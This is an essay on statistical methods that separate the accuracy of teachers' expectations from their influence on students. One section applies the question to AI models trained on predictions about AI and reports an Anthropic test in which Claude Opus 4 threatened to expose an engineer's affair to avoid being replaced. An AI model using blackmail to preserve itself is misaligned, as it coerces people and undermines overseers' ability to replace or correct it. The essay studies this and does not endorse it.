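# Statistical designs for separating expectation accuracy from expectation influence

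## Why a correct forecast does not show what caused the outcome

In September, a teacher expects a student to do well in mathematics, and by June the student has done well. The forecast was correct, but the teacher also taught the student in the months between and may have helped produce the result. Since the 1960s, psychologists, education researchers and economists have developed study designs that try to separate the accuracy of such a belief from its effects. In most of this research, the person who holds the expectation (the perceiver) is a teacher, and the person it is about (the target) is a student. The same difficulty now arises with AI systems, because they learn from text that includes predictions about how AI systems will behave.

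Three explanations fit the teacher's correct forecast, and they differ in what would have happened if the teacher had expected little of the same student. If the explanation is accuracy, the teacher read the student correctly. A low expectation would have been wrong, and the student would have done just as well. If it is influence, the expectation changed what the student learned, perhaps because the teacher set harder work or showed more patience, so a low expectation would have led to less learning. If it is perceptual bias, the expectation changed only the teacher's judgment of the work, so with a low expectation the student would have learned the same amount but received a worse grade.

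Nobody can observe how the same student would have done that year under a different expectation, so researchers need a substitute for that comparison. Perceptual bias is the easiest of the three explanations to isolate, because a test that someone else marks excludes the teacher's judgment. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, notes that teachers' expectations predict grades more strongly than they predict standardized test scores, even when researchers control for earlier grades and achievement. Teachers assign grades but not test scores, so the gap most likely reflects bias. Accuracy and influence are harder to separate, because in both cases the student has really learned more.

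### Merton's definition and the steps of the process

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined it as beginning with "a false definition of the situation", which evokes "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". His example is a fictional bank in 1932 that is solvent but fails because depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit.

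Merton also saw why such episodes go unrecognized. After the bank fails, "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right from the start. Because Merton invented the bank and made it solvent, he knows that the prophet was wrong. A researcher in a real classroom does not know what the student would have achieved without the teacher's expectation.

The requirement that the belief be false is also hard to apply. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It is hard to say whether the belief that the crowd was violent was false beforehand, since the crowd may have had no settled disposition either way. Biggs therefore asks what would have happened if the police had held a different belief. If the crowd would have dispersed without violence had the police shown restraint, the belief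 helped to create the violence. Biggs calls such beliefs "false or arbitrary". As used in the designs in the following sections, influence includes the effects of both false and arbitrary beliefs. A self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense is the narrower case in which influence makes a false expectation come true.

Jussim breaks the classroom self-fulfilling prophecy into three steps. The teacher forms a mistaken expectation, the teacher treats students differently according to that expectation, and the students' achievement changes to match. There is fairly plentiful evidence for the second step. Teachers hold students they expect much of to higher standards and give them a warmer environment. But this does not establish that the different treatment changed the students' achievement. *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, a study of 1,026 first-graders in 64 German classrooms,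 found that early expectations predicted later learning and that teachers' feedback varied with their inaccurate expectations. In the subsample where the researchers examined feedback, it did not account for much of the link between expectation and achievement, so if expectations did affect achievement, they did so mostly through something other than feedback.

### The causal diagram

E is the expectation and Y is the target's actual outcome. Valid predictors are facts about the target that affect the outcome and that a perceiver could use to forecast it. X stands for the valid predictors that researchers have measured, such as last year's test scores, and U for those they have not. For example, a teacher may know that a student has started working with a tutor or has stopped sleeping properly, when no survey records either fact.

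In a diagram of these variables, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Influence is the arrow from E to Y. Expectations can be accurate without that arrow because X has arrows to both E and Y. Past achievement leads the teacher to expect more, and it also leads to higher achievement later. U has arrows to both as well, so E and Y would rise and fall together even if E had no effect on Y. *Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2018) describes this as the central obstacle in its field, since expectations may simply "reflect the same factors that drive educational attainment", and teachers observe some of those factors while the researcher does not.

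Perceptual bias is an effect of the teacher's expectation (E) on the grade, which is the teacher's report of Y. A researcher who uses grades as the outcome will mistake this effect for an effect of E on Y itself.

A further arrow, from Y back to E, is easy to rule out. Researchers measure expectations early in the year and achievement late in the year, and a June test cannot affect a September belief. But measuring E first does not remove the influence of X and U, because the facts behind them were in place before September.

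### Correlation, regression and random assignment

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means they have no straight-line relation and 1 means they rise together in an exact straight line. Teachers' expectations correlate positively with students' later achievement, but they would do so whether the expectations only predicted achievement accurately, only influenced it, or did some of each.

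Researchers add controls to a regression to try to compare like with like. Suppose a group of students all had the same test score last year, but their teachers expected more of some than of others. If the students whose teachers expected more finish the year ahead, differences in last year's score cannot be the reason. Regression makes this comparison for many predictors at once, usually assuming that each has a straight-line relation to the outcome. Each predictor's coefficient is the difference in outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in that predictor while the others stay fixed.

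Teachers' ratings and test scores use different scales, so researchers usually report these coefficients in standard deviations, which measure how far individuals typically lie from the average. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a standardized coefficient of 0.15 means that a student whose teacher was one standard deviation more optimistic would score about two points higher.

In standardized units the diagram becomes an equation:

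Y = b·E + c·X + d·U + other causes unrelated to E

Here b is the influence of the expectation, and c and d are the effects of the measured and unmeasured predictors. The correlation that a researcher observes between expectation and outcome is then

correlation of E and Y = b + c·r(E,X) + d·r(E,U)

where r(E,X) is the correlation between the expectation and the measured predictors, and r(E,U) the same for the unmeasured ones. The term b is influence, and the other two terms are accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.15, c is 0.6, expectations correlate with past achievement at 0.7, and no unmeasured predictor matters. The observed correlation is 0.15 + 0.42, or 0.57. Now set b to zero and let the unmeasured predictors supply the missing 0.15. The correlation is 0.57 again, although in this second case the teacher's belief does nothing at all.

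Regression can remove the X term because X is in the data, but it cannot remove the U term, so the estimated effect of the expectation will include some of U's effect.

Random assignment removes both terms. If a coin toss decides which students a teacher hears good things about, the resulting expectation has no systematic connection with past achievement, tutoring, sleep or anything else about the student. Apart from chance, r(E,X) and r(E,U) are then zero, and any remaining link between E and Y is influence. Rosenthal and Jacobson used this design in their classic 1968 Pygmalion experiment, telling teachers that certain randomly chosen students were about to bloom. The drawback is that the teacher no longer forms the expectation from knowing the student.

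### Whether expectations matter, and how much of the correlation they explain

Arguments about teacher expectations often confuse the question of whether expectations can change outcomes (whether b differs from zero) with the question of how much of the correlation seen in ordinary classrooms is due to b. A research plan listed by Grantome, a database of research grants, treated these questions separately. Its hypotheses were that teacher expectations are self-fulfilling, that they are accurate, and that they predict achievement more through accuracy than through self-fulfillment or bias. The plan noted that the first two hypotheses could both be true.

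The answers can differ sharply. Suppose b stays at 0.15 but the teacher knows nothing about the students, so that expectations have no relation to past achievement. The correlation falls from 0.57 to 0.15, and influence explains all of it instead of about a quarter. The belief has the same effect on the student in both classrooms, and only the teacher's knowledge differs. A small share for influence may therefore mean only that perceivers are well informed, and it does not show that expectations are harmless. Likewise, an experiment in which a planted belief raises test scores does not show that teachers' ordinary forecasts are correct because they are self-fulfilling.

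Jussim reports that in studies that follow students over time and control for earlier achievement, demographics and sometimes motivation, the standardized coefficient for expectations is typically between 0.1 and 0.2. Jussim estimates that accuracy accounts for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between expectations and achievement, and self-fulfilling prophecy for the rest. The *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015), a summary of a 2012 book by Jussim, extends the claim beyond schools and argues that expectations match outcomes mainly because they "reflect rather than cause social reality". The estimated shares depend on the controls. If teachers respond to facts that the controls miss, the calculation counts some accuracy as influence, and the true share for influence is smaller than the estimate.

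### Predictions about AI that AI systems read

Merton thought self-fulfilling prophecies were peculiar to human affairs, since predicting a comet's return does not change its orbit. Language models complicate this contrast because what people write about them can influence how they behave.

A language model is a program that estimates which token (a word or fragment of a word) is likely to come next, and it writes one token at a time. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the web. Midtraining continues this on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used 500 billion tokens for pretraining and 50 billion for midtraining.

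A body of text that large contains a good deal of AI discourse, meaning writing about how AI systems behave or will behave, from science fiction to technical papers on systems that deceive their developers. Tice and colleagues use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that such writing makes models behave worse.

More than one of these explanations could fit a well-known episode. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional scenario in which it was about to be replaced and learned that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model usually threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives a rate of up to 96 percent and reports that the company's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have not blackmailed anyone in this test.

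People had predicted that AI systems would resist being shut down. On the accuracy reading, they were right for the reason they gave, that staying in operation helps with almost any goal a system might have, and the model would have acted the same way if nobody had written the prediction down. On the influence reading, the model had absorbed many stories in which a threatened machine fights back, and it continued the prompt as another such story. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) lean toward the influence reading in *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer Anthropic account of the same research. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and that it "most likely" learned what to expect of AI characters from science fiction.

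Anthropic has better evidence about which stage of training led to the blackmail than about which text did. The company considered whether faulty rewards in post-training had encouraged the behavior, and concluded that it came largely from the pretrained model and that post-training had failed to correct it. But pretraining text also contains many examples of people blackmailing each other to keep their positions, and a model could have learned the tactic from those without reading anything about AI. According to Fortune, the testers had also left the model only two real options, to accept replacement or to attempt blackmail, so a high rate in this test doesn't reliably show how often the model would use blackmail elsewhere.

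In the notation above, E is now the body of predictions in the training data and Y is the model's behavior. U includes whatever real tendencies of AI systems led people to make the predictions. Perceptual bias is also possible, since an evaluator who expects scheming may find it in an ambiguous transcript. The AI case has one practical advantage over the classroom, because a developer can retrain a model from the beginning on different text, while no one can repeat a student's school year with a different teacher's opinion. Each such training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time for the mid-sized models that Tice and colleagues built.

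## Path models that control for valid predictors

Teachers in the Bristol area of England forecast their pupils' results in national examinations very well. Barry, Davies and Morris (2022), in *Investigating how the accuracy of teacher expectations of pupil performance*, found that when a teacher's expectation was one standard deviation higher, the pupil's result was on average 0.88 standard deviations higher at age 11 and 0.92 higher at age 14. With a single predictor in the regression, a standardized coefficient equals the correlation, so these figures combine accuracy and influence in unknown proportions. Barry and colleagues point out that an inaccurate forecast would end up looking accurate if it changed how the pupil behaved.

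To separate accuracy from influence, researchers must also measure what the student was like when the teacher formed the expectation. According to a review cited in *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, about 40 percent of the studies of teacher expectancy effects over three decades took no account of students' actual characteristics. Studies that do account for them usually use a path model, a causal diagram with a number on each arrow. Researchers estimate the numbers by regression.

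### From three correlations to one path

Early in the school year, researchers record the valid predictors X, such as last year's test scores, and the teacher's expectation E. Near the end of the year they measure the outcome Y with a standardized test. They then run two regressions.

The first equation in the path model predicts teachers' expectations (E) from students' records (X). Its coefficient measures how closely the expectations follow the records, which Jussim calls impression accuracy. The second equation predicts students' achievement (Y) from E and X together. Researchers interpret the coefficient on E, the path from expectation to achievement, as influence. They subtract it from the correlation between E and Y and interpret the remainder as what Jussim calls predictive accuracy, meaning that the expectation predicts achievement without causing it.

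When there is one measured predictor and every variable is in standard deviations, three correlations are enough to do the whole calculation. Take these values:

- past achievement and expectation, r(X,E) = 0.70
- past achievement and outcome, r(X,Y) = 0.75
- expectation and outcome, r(E,Y) = 0.60

As before, b is the path from expectation to outcome and c is the path from past achievement to outcome. Each correlation with the outcome is the sum of a direct path and a detour through the other predictor:

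r(E,Y) = b + c·r(X,E)

r(X,Y) = c + b·r(X,E)

Multiplying the second equation by r(X,E) and subtracting it from the first eliminates c:

b = [r(E,Y) − r(X,E)·r(X,Y)] / [1 − r(X,E)²] = (0.60 − 0.525) / 0.51 = 0.147

The 0.525 in the numerator is the correlation we would see if expectations had no effect and only tracked past achievement. The actual correlation is 0.075 higher. The 0.51 in the denominator is the share of the variation in expectations that past achievement leaves unexplained. We can estimate b only from this part, because it reflects differences in expectations among students with the same past achievement.

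The same algebra gives c = 0.647, and 0.147 + 0.647 × 0.70 = 0.60. Influence therefore accounts for 0.147 of the 0.60, or about a quarter, and accuracy accounts for the rest.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the correlation between expectation and outcome. If that correlation were 0.55 instead of 0.60, the path would fall to 0.049 and the share read as influence would fall to 9 percent. A good fit to the data doesn't support the estimate, because a model with three variables and three arrows reproduces any three correlations exactly. It would fit just as well in a classroom where the teacher's belief had no effect but the teacher knew something that X leaves out. The case for reading b as influence depends on the timing of the measurements and the quality of X.

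The numbers are invented, but the result is typical of real studies. The path coefficient of 0.147 is in the middle of the range Jussim gives for the field, and the split between accuracy and influence is close to his estimate.

### The reflection-construction model

Jussim set out the theory behind this reading in 1991 as the reflection-construction model. Expectations reflect social reality when they track what students have already achieved. They construct social reality when they change what students go on to achieve, and they can also construct perceived reality when they change only how the teacher judges the work. The model assigns a path to each process, so a researcher can estimate all three from the same students and compare their sizes. An experiment that tests only whether planted expectations have an effect cannot provide that comparison, because it removes accuracy by design.

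Jussim recalls that the model grew out of his own puzzling results. He searched the literature for studies that compared accuracy with self-fulfilling prophecy and found "little basis for claiming expectancy effects were powerful and pervasive". He also found that educational psychologists had been documenting for years that teachers' expectations were largely accurate, while social psychologists kept emphasizing the power of false beliefs.

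### Grades compared with standardized tests

To estimate perceptual bias, researchers run two regressions with the same students and predictors, one for the grade the teacher gives and one for a standardized test score. Influence raises both, while bias raises only the grade. If the path from expectation to grade were 0.35 and the path to test score were 0.15 (invented figures), the estimated bias would be the difference, 0.20.

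Jussim reports that influence and bias together often explain about half of the link between early expectations and grades, and accuracy explains the other half. For test scores, accuracy explains all but a quarter to a third of the link.

The subtraction assumes that the grade and the test measure the same thing, but grades also reward effort, behavior and homework. A teacher who knows in October which students hand in their work can, without any bias, predict students' grades more accurately than their test scores. Controlling for earlier grades removes much of this problem because those grades reflect students' earlier habits, but it cannot account for changes in those habits this year. An unreliable test would also widen the gap, because random error in an outcome lowers the standardized coefficients of all its predictors.

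Over a longer period, bias can also turn into influence. Fischbach, Baudson and colleagues (2013), in *Do teacher judgments of student intelligence predict life outcomes?*, describe how a teacher's mistaken belief could distort a grade that then helps to decide which educational path the student takes. A study that ends in June would record only the bias, although the bias may affect the student's later education.

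### The earlier method of cross-lagged correlation

Before path models with controls became standard, researchers often tried to find the direction of causation by measuring expectations and achievement at two times, such as fall and spring, and comparing two correlations. If fall expectations correlated more strongly with spring achievement than fall achievement did with spring expectations, researchers concluded that expectations were the predominant cause.

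David Rogosa's *A Critique of Cross-Lagged Correlation* (1980) showed that the comparison does not support such conclusions, because the two correlations depend on how stable each variable is over time as well as on any causal effect. For example, expectations and achievement might correlate at 0.60 in the fall without either affecting the other, and achievement might be more stable from fall to spring (0.80) than expectations are (0.50). Fall expectations would then correlate with spring achievement at 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, and fall achievement would correlate with spring expectations at 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. A researcher using the old rule would wrongly conclude that expectations were the cause.

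A regression on the same data that controls for fall achievement correctly gives a path of zero from fall expectations to spring achievement (0.48 − 0.60 × 0.80 = 0). Measuring both variables repeatedly is still useful for studying effects in both directions. *The Role of Teachers' Expectations in the Association between Children's SES*, a kindergarten study that measured everything at one point in time, recommends cross-lagged panel research because children also influence their teachers.

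### Residual expectations

Some researchers first isolate the unexplained part of the expectation and then test what it predicts. They regress E on X to predict the teacher's expectation from each student's record, then subtract this prediction from the teacher's actual expectation. The residual is positive if the teacher expected more than the record warranted and negative if the teacher expected less. Madon, Jussim and Eccles (1997) introduced this approach in a study of 98 teachers and 1,539 students in sixth-grade mathematics.

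Regressing the outcome on the residual gives the same answer as the path model. In the worked example, the residual has a variance of 0.51 and a covariance with the outcome of 0.60 − 0.70 × 0.75, or 0.075. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance, 0.075 / 0.51, which is again 0.147. The answers match because a regression that controls for X already uses only the part of E that X does not explain, so removing the explained part beforehand does not change the slope.

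The standardized coefficient does change. The residual varies less than the original expectation, with a standard deviation of √0.51, or 0.714, so one standard deviation of the residual is a smaller change in expectation. The standardized coefficient therefore drops from 0.147 to 0.147 × 0.714, or 0.105, even though the estimated effect of raising an expectation by a given amount is the same. Readers who compare the two kinds of study without converting will think that the effects in residual studies are smaller than they are.

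In *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, the German study of first-graders by Sarah Gentrup and colleagues, teachers rated on a five-point scale how well they expected each child to be doing by the end of the year. Gentrup's team regressed these ratings on the children's scores on tests of early achievement, reasoning and working memory, and on their self-reported motivation. These predictors explained about 34 percent of the variation in expectations for German and 37 percent for mathematics.

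The residuals predicted achievement at the end of the year, with standardized coefficients of 0.21 in reading and 0.09 in mathematics. These coefficients are per standard deviation of the residuals, which was 0.79 for German and 0.69 for mathematics. Most path models instead use the standard deviation of the original ratings, which was 0.97 for German and 0.88 for mathematics. In those units, the coefficients are about 0.26 and 0.11. The reading estimate is above Jussim's typical range, and the mathematics estimate is near the bottom of it.

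Gentrup and colleagues call the residual "teacher expectation inaccuracy", a strong name for something that, as they acknowledge, also contains measurement error and anything true that the teachers noticed and the tests missed. They counted an expectation as accurate if its residual was within one standard deviation of zero, which made 67 percent of expectations accurate in German and 71 percent in mathematics. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 68 percent of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average, however good or bad the teachers are, so the resemblance to Jussim's two-thirds to three-quarters is coincidental. When the researchers narrowed the band to half a standard deviation, only about 40 percent of expectations counted as accurate.

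The study's timing is an advantage. Most earlier researchers measured expectations after teachers had known their students for months or years. By then an expectation may already have raised a student's achievement, and a model that controls for that achievement will count the gain as accuracy. The German team collected expectations and test scores in the first weeks of first grade, when the teachers had had little time to affect the children or to learn things about them that the tests missed. The motivation measure is weaker because the interviews took place in the middle of the year. If a teacher's low opinion had discouraged a child by February, controlling for motivation would hide part of the effect of that opinion.

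Sorting the children also made it possible to compare expectations that were too high with those that were too low. In reading, children whose teachers expected too much finished 0.25 standard deviations ahead of children whose teachers' expectations were accurate, and those whose teachers expected too little finished 0.42 behind. In mathematics, children whose teachers expected too much finished 0.14 ahead, and the difference for those whose teachers expected too little was not statistically significant. Madon, Jussim and Eccles had found a weak tendency for overestimates to predict achievement more strongly than underestimates. The mathematics results agree with that finding but the reading results show the opposite, so it remains unclear whether teachers' mistakes help students more than they harm them.

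### Forty years in Luxembourg

Fischbach and colleagues followed students in Luxembourg over 40 years. In 1968, teachers rated the intelligence of their sixth-graders on a five-point scale, and the children, who were about 12, took an intelligence test. In 2008, researchers interviewed a sample of them at about age 52, and roughly half of those interviewed agreed to retake the test. The analysis covers 731 people.

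The simplest model has the same three variables as the worked example. Childhood intelligence correlated at 0.51 with the teacher's rating and at 0.75 with adult intelligence, and the rating correlated at 0.50 with adult intelligence. The path from the rating to adult intelligence is therefore (0.50 − 0.51 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.51²), or 0.16, which matches the published value. Jussim attributes about a third of the 0.50 correlation to influence and two thirds to accuracy, in line with the rest of the field.

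But Fischbach's team also had data on the children's school grades, sex, nationality and parents' occupations. When the model included all of these, the path to adult intelligence fell to 0.05 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The table gives the same comparison for three other outcomes from the same study.

| Outcome | Correlation with teacher's rating | Path, controlling for childhood intelligence | Path, with all controls |
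|---|---|---|---|
| Adult intelligence | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Years of education | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Occupational status | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Freedom from health limitations | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

When childhood intelligence is the only control, influence appears to explain more than 80 percent of the link between a teacher's rating and a student's occupational status 40 years later, but with the full set of controls it explains 28 percent. Childhood intelligence is a good control for adult intelligence, but it correlates at only 0.34 with occupational status, so it leaves out most of what a teacher could have noticed that is relevant to a career. These teachers had noticed much of it. They were asked about intelligence, but their ratings correlated at 0.79 with the children's grades and at only 0.51 with the intelligence test. A predictor that is valid for one outcome can be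 a poor control for another, so the split between accuracy and influence has to be judged separately for each outcome.

Controlling for grades, however, can remove some of the influence that the model is supposed to measure, because teachers award grades, and a teacher's high opinion may already have raised a child's marks or helped the child learn more. Leaving grades out makes much of the teacher's accuracy look like influence. Researchers cannot tell from the data which version of the model is closer to the truth.

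The researchers also split the correlation differently from Jussim, so comparing their summary with his can mislead. They multiplied the path from childhood intelligence to the rating (0.51) by the path from the rating to adult intelligence (0.16) and called the result, 0.08, the accuracy parameter. They called the remaining 0.08 of the second path the expectancy parameter and concluded that the predictive power of teachers' judgments was split about evenly between the two. Jussim would count the whole 0.16 as influence and look for accuracy in the rest of the correlation.

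Jussim's split fits the definitions used here better. If a teacher correctly sees that a child is bright and gives the child harder work, and the child learns more as a result, the teacher's belief has influenced the outcome. This is not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because the belief was correct. The product of the two paths measures this kind of influence, and it would be zero if teachers' judgments had no effect.

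A final version of the model added years of education between the rating and intelligence at 52, and almost all of the remaining link ran through it. Students with higher ratings stayed in education slightly longer (a path of 0.11), and people with more education scored higher at 52 (a path of 0.16). Multiplying the two paths gives an indirect effect of about 0.02 on adult intelligence. This is tiny, but Fischbach and colleagues note that it could last a lifetime, because few people return to school after 52.

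### How large is a small effect?

Jussim tabulated every quantitative study he knew of that had estimated self-fulfilling prophecies in ordinary classrooms. The estimates ranged from 0 to 0.4, with a simple average of 0.17. When he weighted the studies by sample size, the average dropped to 0.07, because the larger studies had found much smaller effects. The correlation between sample size and effect size was −0.71.

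He attributes this pattern to chance and selective publication. Estimates from small samples vary widely, and journals seldom publish results that are not statistically significant. A small study needs a large estimate to reach significance, so the small studies that are published are disproportionately those that overestimated the effect. One example of a small study with a large estimate, reviewed by Fischbach and colleagues, followed 110 four-year-olds for 14 years and reported a path of 0.37 from their preschool teachers' judgments to their high school grades.

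The weighted average is the better guide if all the studies estimated the same effect, which is doubtful. Jussim reports stronger effects in first, second and seventh grade, and suggests that students are more susceptible when they enter unfamiliar surroundings. If the large studies covered more students in familiar surroundings, some of the difference between 0.17 and 0.07 reflects real variation in the effect.

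The *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* concludes from figures like these that accuracy dominates, and that errors, biases and self-fulfilling prophecies are on average "weak, fragile, and fleeting", although occasionally powerful. Gentrup and colleagues obtained estimates similar in size to those of earlier studies but attach more importance to them. They note that such effects are small to medium by guidelines that draw on 708 meta-analyses of individual differences, so they are not unusually weak for psychology. Their study covered only one school year, and effects might build up over several. Other studies have also found that teachers systematically underestimate children from poorer and immigrant families, so even a modest effect could widen the gaps between groups.

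Jussim replies that, given the numbers in his table, it is unclear "how researchers can justify testaments to the power of self-fulfilling prophecies". In *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Jussim and Harber (2005) concluded from 35 years of research that the effects do not accumulate greatly, either over time or from one teacher to the next, and may be more likely to fade. A later study of 966 children, described by Fischbach and colleagues, found the same pattern. After controls for earlier achievement, first-grade teachers' judgments of mathematical ability predicted achievement with a coefficient of 0.36 in third grade but only 0.09 in fifth grade.

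The fading of expectation effects weakens the argument that they accumulate, but does not rule it out. These studies mostly follow the effect of one teacher's expectation. A child whose background leads each new teacher to expect too little would face a new low expectation every year, and an average over all students can hide how the yearly effects add up for that child.

In the German data, if the whole path reflects teacher influence, a child whose teacher expected one residual standard deviation more than the child's record warranted would score about 0.6 points higher on the mathematics test and about 8 points higher on the reading test after one year. The average child gained 11.6 points in mathematics and 84 in reading over that year, so the extra optimism was associated with about a twentieth of a year's progress in mathematics and a little under a tenth in reading. Jussim can fairly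 call that small compared with what children learn regardless of their teachers' opinions, but a school could still reasonably want it for every child.

The two sides disagree least about students whom the average effect describes poorly. Madon, Jussim and Eccles found that teachers' perceptions predicted achievement more strongly for low achievers than for high achievers. Jussim and Harber accept that powerful self-fulfilling prophecies may occur among students from stigmatized groups, and Jussim reports that some of the largest recorded effects come from African American students, students from poorer families and students with a history of low achievement. He also cautions that far fewer studies have looked for conditions that produce larger effects than have estimated the average effect.

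## How missing and poorly measured predictors distort the estimate

People who debate whether a path of about 0.15 is small assume that the path measures influence. The path of 0.147 in the worked example came from comparing students with the same past achievement whose teachers had different expectations of them. The teachers may have had good reasons for expecting different things, and those reasons may have affected the students' results regardless of what the teachers believed.

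### The omitted-variable formula

The derivation starts from the earlier equation for the outcome, where b is influence and U stands for the unmeasured predictors:

Y = b·E + c·X + d·U + other causes

A researcher who has no measure of U regresses Y on E and X alone. This does not remove U from the result, because E and X partly predict it:

U = δ·E + λ·X + a remainder unrelated to either

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

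Y = (b + d·δ)·E + (c + d·λ)·X + causes unrelated to E and X

so that

estimated path = b + d·δ

The error is d·δ, where d is U's effect on the outcome and δ (delta) is the difference in U associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in expectation among students with the same X. This association does not mean that the expectation changes U. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, describe the error as the omitted variable's "impact times its imbalance". If either factor is zero, omitting U does not bias the estimate. For example, a teacher may know which students play football, but the researcher can leave this out if football has no connection with mathematics scores.

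Motivation is a more serious omission. Suppose the teacher can see how motivated each student is and the researcher cannot. Among students with the same past achievement, those for whom the teacher's expectation is one standard deviation higher are 0.42 standard deviations more motivated, and each standard deviation of motivation adds 0.35 to the June score. If the teacher's belief has no effect, the estimated path is 0 + 0.35 × 0.42, or 0.147. The researcher would report the same influence as in the worked example, even though the estimate would come entirely from the teacher's accuracy.

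A weaker association than the figure of 0.42 suggests can produce this error. If motivation is unrelated to past achievement, it only needs to correlate at 0.21 with the teacher's expectation and at 0.35 with the June score. The three correlations in the worked example (0.70, 0.75 and 0.60) stay the same, so the researcher could not detect the mistake from the data.

The difference between 0.21 and 0.42 is a side effect of controlling for past achievement. Motivation contributes 0.35 × 0.21, or about 0.075, to the correlation between expectation and outcome. Past achievement accounts for 49 percent of the variation in expectations, and once the regression removes that part, motivation makes up a larger share of what is left. Its contribution to the path is therefore 0.075 / 0.51, or 0.147. Controlling for past achievement nearly doubles the error from omitting motivation, but it is still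 worthwhile because it lowers the estimate from 0.60 to 0.147 when the true value is zero.

In the American data that Papageorge and colleagues analyzed, teachers expected more of students with higher family incomes and better ninth-grade grades, and they probably also responded to facts the survey didn't record. The estimated effect of expectations on college completion shrank as the researchers added controls, with the largest drop when they added ninth-grade grades. We can't tell from these estimates how much further the effect would have fallen if the survey had recorded everything the teachers knew.

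### Noise in the controls

A researcher who controls for test scores can still fail to control fully for ability, because tests measure it imperfectly. The reliability of a test, ρ (rho), is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences among students. The rest is noise from lucky guesses, poor sleep and the particular questions asked.

Suppose two students both scored 100 last year, but their teacher expects more of one of them. A likely reason is that this student had a bad day and is more able than the score shows. That student will tend to do better in June whatever the teacher believes. A regression that controls for last year's score treats the two students as equally able, so it attributes the difference in June to the teacher's expectation.

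To find the size of the error, let A be true ability, and suppose that influence is zero and that ability is the only thing connecting expectation with outcome. The correlation of E and Y is then r(A,E)·r(A,Y). Noise in the test multiplies each of its correlations with other variables by √ρ. Putting these values into the formula for the path gives

estimated path = r(A,E)·r(A,Y)·(1 − ρ) / [1 − r(A,E)²·ρ]

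With correlations of 0.70 and 0.75 and a reliability of 0.85, this is 0.525 × 0.15 / (1 − 0.49 × 0.85), or 0.135. The true influence is zero, yet the estimate falls inside the range of 0.1 to 0.2 that researchers usually report as influence. The error depends heavily on the quality of the test:

| Reliability of the past-achievement test | Estimated path when influence is zero |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
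| 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.85 | 0.135 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.70 | 0.24 |

The calculation assumes that teachers judge ability from daily contact with students, so the test's errors do not affect their expectations. If a teacher knew only the students' scores from last year, controlling for those scores would be enough, however noisy they were. Real teachers are probably between these two cases, since they see both the scores and the students.

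*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) demonstrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days although neither causes the other. It uses a simulation of 120 days in which the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 92 percent of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths even after controlling for the heat ratings.

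Larger samples make such false findings more common. When there is no effect, a conventional significance test should still report one 5 percent of the time. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 3,000 people, correlations of 0.3 and a respectable reliability of 0.8, it did so 16 percent of the time. With 30,000 people and correlations of only 0.2, the rate was 25 percent. A larger sample reduces chance error but not bias, so a biased estimate is more likely to be statistically significant. Teachers' expectations correlate with ability far more strongly than the variables in those scenarios correlate with each other. In a study of 1,500 students, the spurious path of 0.135 would be more than five standard errors from zero. Jussim obtained an average of 0.07 by giving large studies more weight, which addresses chance and selective publication but, for the same reason, not measurement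 error in the controls.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, regression methods that can represent measurement error explicitly. Researchers with several measures of the same trait can estimate their reliability from how well the measures agree. Those with a single measure can assume a range of reliabilities and see where the conclusion changes. Correcting for measurement error makes the estimate less certain, so it requires more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.1 when predictor and control overlap strongly, a study needs about 800 people if the control is measured perfectly and about 1,600 if its reliability is 0.8. At a reliability of 0.4, the study seems to need tens of thousands.

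A model that allows for measurement error can still distort the estimate if the researcher treats the control as perfectly measured. *The Role of Teachers' Expectations in the Association between Children's SES*, a kindergarten study of 3,948 children in Flanders, allowed for error in its measure of teachers' expectations but set the error in the September achievement tests to zero. The same assumption can be applied to a simpler model with three of the study's variables. September mathematics scores correlated at 0.85 with May scores, and teachers' belief that a child could succeed in higher education correlated at 0.62 with both. If the September scores are treated as free of error, the path from belief to May achievement is (0.62 − 0.62 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.62²), or 0.15.

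The study reports internal-consistency reliabilities between 0.83 and 0.93 for its instruments. Correcting for noise in the September test means dividing both 0.62 × 0.85 and 0.62² by that test's reliability. The path falls to 0.09 if the reliability is 0.93, and to zero if it is 0.85. A reliability of 0.85 is an extreme case, because if the May test was equally reliable, the children's true ranking in mathematics could not have changed during the year. Some of the path therefore probably remains after the correction. But the teachers gave their opinions in February, after five months in which they could learn things about the children that no September test could show.

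### Errors that hide influence

Omitted variables and noisy tests can make the path too large, but other errors make it too small. The path is therefore not an upper limit on influence, and a small path does not show that influence is small.

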